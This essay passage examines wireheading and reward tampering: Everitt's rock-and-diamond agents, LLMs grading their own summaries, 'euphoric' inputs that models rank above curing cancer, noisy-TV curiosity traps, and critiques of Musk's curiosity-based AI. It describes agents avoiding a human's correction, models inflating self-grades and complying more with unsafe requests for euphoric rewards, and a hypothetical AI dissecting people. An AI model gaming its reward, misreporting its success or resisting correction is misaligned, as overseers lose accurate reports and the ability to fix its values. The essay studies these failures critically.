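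### Judging the future by present values

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) looked for designs that would give an agent no reason to tamper with its reward. Their main example is a simple game in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent can change its own reward function by stepping on tiles that switch the reward for a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1.

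Suppose the agent can reach one diamond and three rocks, and its present reward function gives +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock. It could push in only the diamond and score 1, or switch the reward for rocks to +1, push in everything and score 4. An ordinary reward-seeker chooses the second plan because it maximizes the reward it will receive. An agent that judges both plans by its present function scores the second at 1 − 3 = −2, so it chooses the first plan and leaves the reward function unchanged.

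The ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>t</sub>), where S<sub>t</sub> is the state of the world at time t and Θ<sub>t</sub> is the reward function at that time. The other agent, planning at time k, maximises the sum of R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>k</sub>). Similarly, a scientist might refuse a pill that would rewrite her desires because she judges that future by what she wants now.

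This protects bad values as well as good ones. In one version of the game, the reward function wrongly rewards rocks at first, and a human user will correct it if the agent passes by. An agent that expects its later actions to follow whatever reward function it has then has a reason to avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its present reward function will always control its actions. It neither seeks nor avoids the user, so it passes by, gets the correction and collects diamonds. But it won't protect its values from accidental changes either. People face a similar choice. If the boy who wanted to be a soldier had resisted every influence that might change his mind, he would never have come to love music.

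An agent can also leave its reward function alone and fake the function's inputs. For instance, an agent rewarded for finding diamonds could tape pictures of them to its camera lens. Everitt and colleagues count virtual reality as a human example. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that reward should depend on what an agent believes about the world, not on what it observes. An agent that has just taped pictures to its lens doesn't believe it has found diamonds, so it would get no reward for the trick.

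This works only if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the reward function can interpret them. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts the need for accuracy, but points out that an agent with inaccurate beliefs has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

These designs would stop an agent from wireheading itself, but not from wireheading everyone else. A hedonist planner who cares about the world has no reason to falsify her records of how much pleasure it contains. She can create a hundred stimulated minds, and the pleasure she records will be real. Everitt and colleagues say that their designs leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function, and hedonists and their critics disagree about what that function should contain.

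### Adding truth to the planner's sum

Suppose the planner also counts truth as a good, and each of her ten ordinary lives contains t units of it while the hundred stimulated minds contain none. The ordinary lives are then worth 10(8 + t) in total, which exceeds the stimulated minds' 1,000 only if t is above 92, the same threshold as for any other good. If t is 20, truth adds more than twice as much value to an ordinary life as pleasure does, but the ten lives total only 280, so the planner still chooses the stimulated minds.

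She could give truth more weight. If t is 100, the ordinary lives win by 1,080 to 1,000. But then one joyless life in contact with reality is worth more than twelve happy, deluded lives with 8 units of pleasure each, which few people who value truth would accept. The weight she needs also depends on how much energy a stimulated mind uses. If someone invents one that runs on half as much, the planner can create two hundred of them, and t has to be above 192 for the ordinary lives to win. It would be strange if truth became more valuable whenever wireheading needed less energy.

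A large weight also creates a new shortcut. Suppose a small mind that needs 2 units of energy can feel 10 units of pleasure and know enough to get the full 100 for truth. Fifty such minds would be worth 5,500, about five times as much as the ordinary lives. The planner would no longer build wireheads, but she would replace people with whichever minds need the least energy to count as knowing something.

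She could multiply pleasure by truth instead of adding them. Suppose truth is a score from 0 to 1, and ordinary people score 1. Their total is still 80, and the stimulated minds are worth nothing if they score 0. This excludes wireheads even if truth counts for little in other choices, but the result is sensitive to small errors in the scores. If each stimulated mind scores 0.1 because it at least knows that it is enjoying itself, the hundred minds are together worth 100, which is again more than the ordinary people's 80.

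Multiplying also gives absurd results for pain. A deluded man in agony would have a life worth −10 × 0 = 0. The planner could multiply only pleasure by truth and count pain in full, but this is unfair to creatures that understand very little. A dog with 8 units of pleasure, 1 unit of pain and a truth score of 0.05 would have a life worth 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, which would imply that it would be better if this happy dog had never lived.

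A third option is to cap the value of pleasure. Like van der Deijl's limit, a cap on each life doesn't stop her from creating more lives. A cap on the total works better. Suppose pleasure counts only up to 500 units across the whole world, and each ordinary life has 20 units of truth. The best plan is then five ordinary people and 46 stimulated minds, who together have exactly 500 units of pleasure and 100 units of truth. Some ordinary people survive even if truth is worth very little, but most of the population are wireheads.

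Under the cap, curing someone's depression adds nothing to the world's value once the world contains more than 500 units of pleasure. The planner would also need to know how much pleasure exists on distant planets before deciding whether to help her neighbour.

Accepting that truth is good isn't enough to reject a world of wireheads. The result depends on how truth combines with pleasure, and a person can be sure that truth is good without having any idea which rule for combining them is right.

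### Language models that grade their own work

In November 2025, Africa and Ting tested what happens when an agent grades its own performance. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit sums, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarise news articles in one sentence. They did three sets of runs, with 500 rounds in each run.

In the first set, the reward was an outside score for the model's answer. In the second, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the reward was the model's own grade.

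When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the outside score stayed near 0.05. When the reward came from outside, that score was about 0.20. The outside score measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, so even good summaries usually score well below 1. Self-grades for summaries were about 0.92 higher than the outside scores when they determined the reward, and about 0.55 higher when they didn't. This suggests that the models were already overconfident and that the reward made them much more so. For film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, the gap was only about 0.20.

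In the third set of runs, the reward didn't depend on the answer, so it isn't surprising that training produced high grades. The result doesn't show that either model wanted reward or planned to cheat, because training makes whatever earns reward more common. Mistral still got about 75% of its sums right while inflating its grades, so an agent can fake success and keep doing some of the work.

The experiment does show how pursuing a value like truth can go wrong. If a model's own assessment is the only measure of its accuracy, training for accuracy becomes training for confidence. A person is in a similar position if her only test of understanding something is feeling that she does. The effect was largest for summaries, and judgements of beauty and wisdom are even harder to check than summaries.

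### A reward with a limit

A cap might help here too, since nobody can gain much by faking a reward that soon runs out. In November 2026 Metoyer tested this in a game where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, the agent earned reward by relieving three artificial needs: to see new things, pick things up and open doors. The total reward from relief was capped at 0.75 per game.

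Some agents also had an action that reset all their needs to zero. Without it, 71 of 80 training runs produced an agent that reliably finished the game, compared with only 2 of 80 with it. In a second game, all 20 runs without the reset succeeded and none of the 20 with it did.

These agents failed even at maximising their own reward. An agent that never finished could earn at most 0.75, while in a check of 200 layouts of the game, one that used the reset once or twice and then finished could earn at least 1.46. Most of the agents never learned to do this and ended up acting almost at random. In two of the four versions of the first game, they used the reset less often than an agent choosing actions blindly would have. Metoyer therefore describes the result as a failure to learn the task rather than a learned preference for the reset. One likely reason for the failure is that an agent whose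 needs are already near zero gets almost no reward for picking up the key, so it has little to guide it towards the door.

Adding a penalty for the reset solved the problem. In one version of the game, the number of successful runs out of 20 rose from 1 with no penalty to 3 with a penalty of 0.01 and 20 with a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer had predicted that 0.1 would be too small. We can't safely assume that a penalty would work on people, since the woman with the electrode in her thalamus suffered much worse consequences and kept turning the dial.

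A cap can therefore make wireheading a bad choice without preventing it. The planner knew every option and picked the best one, but people and trained machines have to find good options by trying things, and an easy reward can keep them from finding better ones.

### What language models ranked above a cure for cancer

The agents in these experiments had very simple rewards. Large language models learn from human writing, which is full of praise for truth, kindness and medical progress, so they might seem harder to satisfy with a shortcut. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) describes a search for such shortcuts.

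The researchers measured functional wellbeing, their term for how far a model behaves as if some experiences are good for it and others bad. They had models choose between pairs of experiences and converted the choices into scores. They then looked for inputs with the highest possible scores and called these inputs "euphorics".

Researchers made euphoric images by starting with random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise a model's score for the image. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the study, one model's score began at about −2, passed its score for the best natural picture after about 75 steps and levelled off near 4.5. People still see only coloured static in the finished images, but models describe them as kittens, baby pandas, or a smiling woman holding a laughing baby.

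The researchers then had models rank 30 images, including euphoric ones, alongside 644 written descriptions. The euphoric images ranked above 97 to 100% of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends". In another test, models chose 100 times among four unlabelled options, one of which led to euphoric images. Three models picked that option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

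The researchers also made euphoric texts, one of which describes sunlight through leaves, fresh bread, a cup of tea and a loved one's hand. The Center for AI Safety reports that in contrived settings, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. Models also complied with more unsafe requests when offered euphoric images as a reward, though the increase was usually less than 5 percentage points.

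The cancer result sounds worse than it is. The models were comparing a picture with a sentence, not deciding whether cancer would be cured. A doctor might enjoy a picture of kittens more than the words "cancer is cured" and still prefer the cure. The choice against saving a life is closer to a real sacrifice, but it was still hypothetical. In *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026), the philosopher Jeff Sebo says that models may be playing a character, representing what a helpful assistant would feel.

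The images also have little or no effect on models other than the one they were made for, so they probably exploit quirks of that model. But general confusion doesn't explain the effect, because the models did about as well as before on standard tests of ability. The researchers optimised only the models' choices, but other measures changed too. For example, the models' ratings of their own wellbeing rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7.

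Whether or not the models feel anything, the study illustrates how a shortcut can outscore most of the things a system values. The models gave high scores to many things that people also care about, but a simple search still found something that scored higher than nearly all of them. Someone trying to satisfy these preferences as fully as possible might fill data centres with static. The Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 20* warns that blindly maximising AI preferences is unlikely to produce outcomes that people want.

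### The noisy television

Researchers have known since 1991 that an agent that values novelty can still get stuck on one source of stimulation, even though it should get bored with any single stimulus. That year, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learning agent for curiosity, measured by how wrong its predictions turned out to be. Such an agent should leave places it understands and explore places it doesn't. But if part of its world is random, its predictions there never improve, so it has no reason to leave.

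The usual illustration is a television that shows random pictures or static. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by putting a television in a virtual maze and letting curious agents change the channel. The television drastically slowed their learning, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) calls this the "couch-potato" issue.

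Researchers have tried several ways around this problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes an early one, which was to reward the agent for reducing its errors over time. Suppose an agent's error in a new room falls from 10 to 2 as it learns, while its error in front of the television stays at 10. The agent earns 8 for the room and nothing for the television, whereas rewarding error itself would favour the television. Another method ignores anything the agent can't affect. This works when the agent has no control over the television, but fails when it has a remote control.

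Every pattern of static on the television really is new, and the agent really can't predict it, so nothing is being faked. But the designers wanted the agent to learn, and they rewarded it for being surprised. An agent can therefore care about the actual world, with no delusion box, and still spend its life on something worthless.

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker may have the same weakness. It assumes that a computer program generates its world and tries to rule out as many programs as it can. Each coin toss rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so the agent could find coin tosses endlessly informative. People who value complexity have a similar problem if they measure it by the length of the shortest description, since noise then scores highest. They can switch to a better measure, as the researchers did, but they can't tell that noise is the wrong result until they know what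 they were hoping to find.

### Musk's proposal for AI

Elon Musk has proposed building AI around some of these values. When he launched xAI in 2023, he said he wanted a maximally curious and truth-seeking AI, and that it would favour humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not". He preferred this to programming morality into the AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. In a podcast in November 2025, he said that truth, beauty and curiosity matter most for AI.

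Newsio's *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* reports why Musk wants AI to value truth, beauty and curiosity. He says an AI that has to believe falsehoods will reach bad conclusions and may "go insane". He considers some appreciation of beauty important, and says "you know it when you see it". He also says a curious AI will find it more interesting to see humanity continue than to exterminate it. In an undated remark on the quotation site Quotewise, Musk goes further: "If AI cares about those three things, it will care about us."

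Scott Alexander objected to the 2023 version in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but this rarely benefits the flies. He argued that an AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and make half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might learn enough about us and move on to something else. Or it might find it more efficient to study humanity by dissecting a few thousand people and running crude simulations of the rest.

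Even an AI that never lost interest in people might not need many of them. Suppose it finds the first human worth 10 units of interest, and each further one half as interesting as the one before. Eight billion people are then worth just under 20 units in total, and the first five account for more than 19. Although real people differ more than this assumes, curiosity gives the AI a reason to keep a varied sample of them but no reason to care how they feel.

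Alexander also doubted that anyone could give an AI the right kind of curiosity. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, which many different goals would produce. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system might explore jungles and distant moons during training, then destroy the solar system later because an empty one is easy to know completely. An AI whose curiosity tracked mathematical complexity might eventually replace people with random noise. He expected most formal definitions of curiosity to have some dull "superstimulus" like this, as the television was for the agents in front of it.

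Adding truth and beauty doesn't answer the first objection. Accurate beliefs help an AI do whatever it wants, including harm, and it can have them about rocks as easily as about people. An AI that studied and admired Moore's beautiful, empty world could have all three of Musk's values in a universe without humans. For an AI to care about us, somebody has to include that among its values, as Sutskever's proposal about sentient life tries to do.

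Musk's list is more useful as a defence against self-deception. An AI whose goal is an accurate picture of the world has a reason to avoid the delusion box, and designs like Hibbard's need such a picture to work. Alexander agreed that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it wasn't the whole plan. But he thought Musk should first build an AI that follows orders. Musk could then tell it to be curious, and to stop if it began dissecting people. If he made curiosity its basic goal from the start, he would still be choosing the AI's values, but he couldn't undo the choice.
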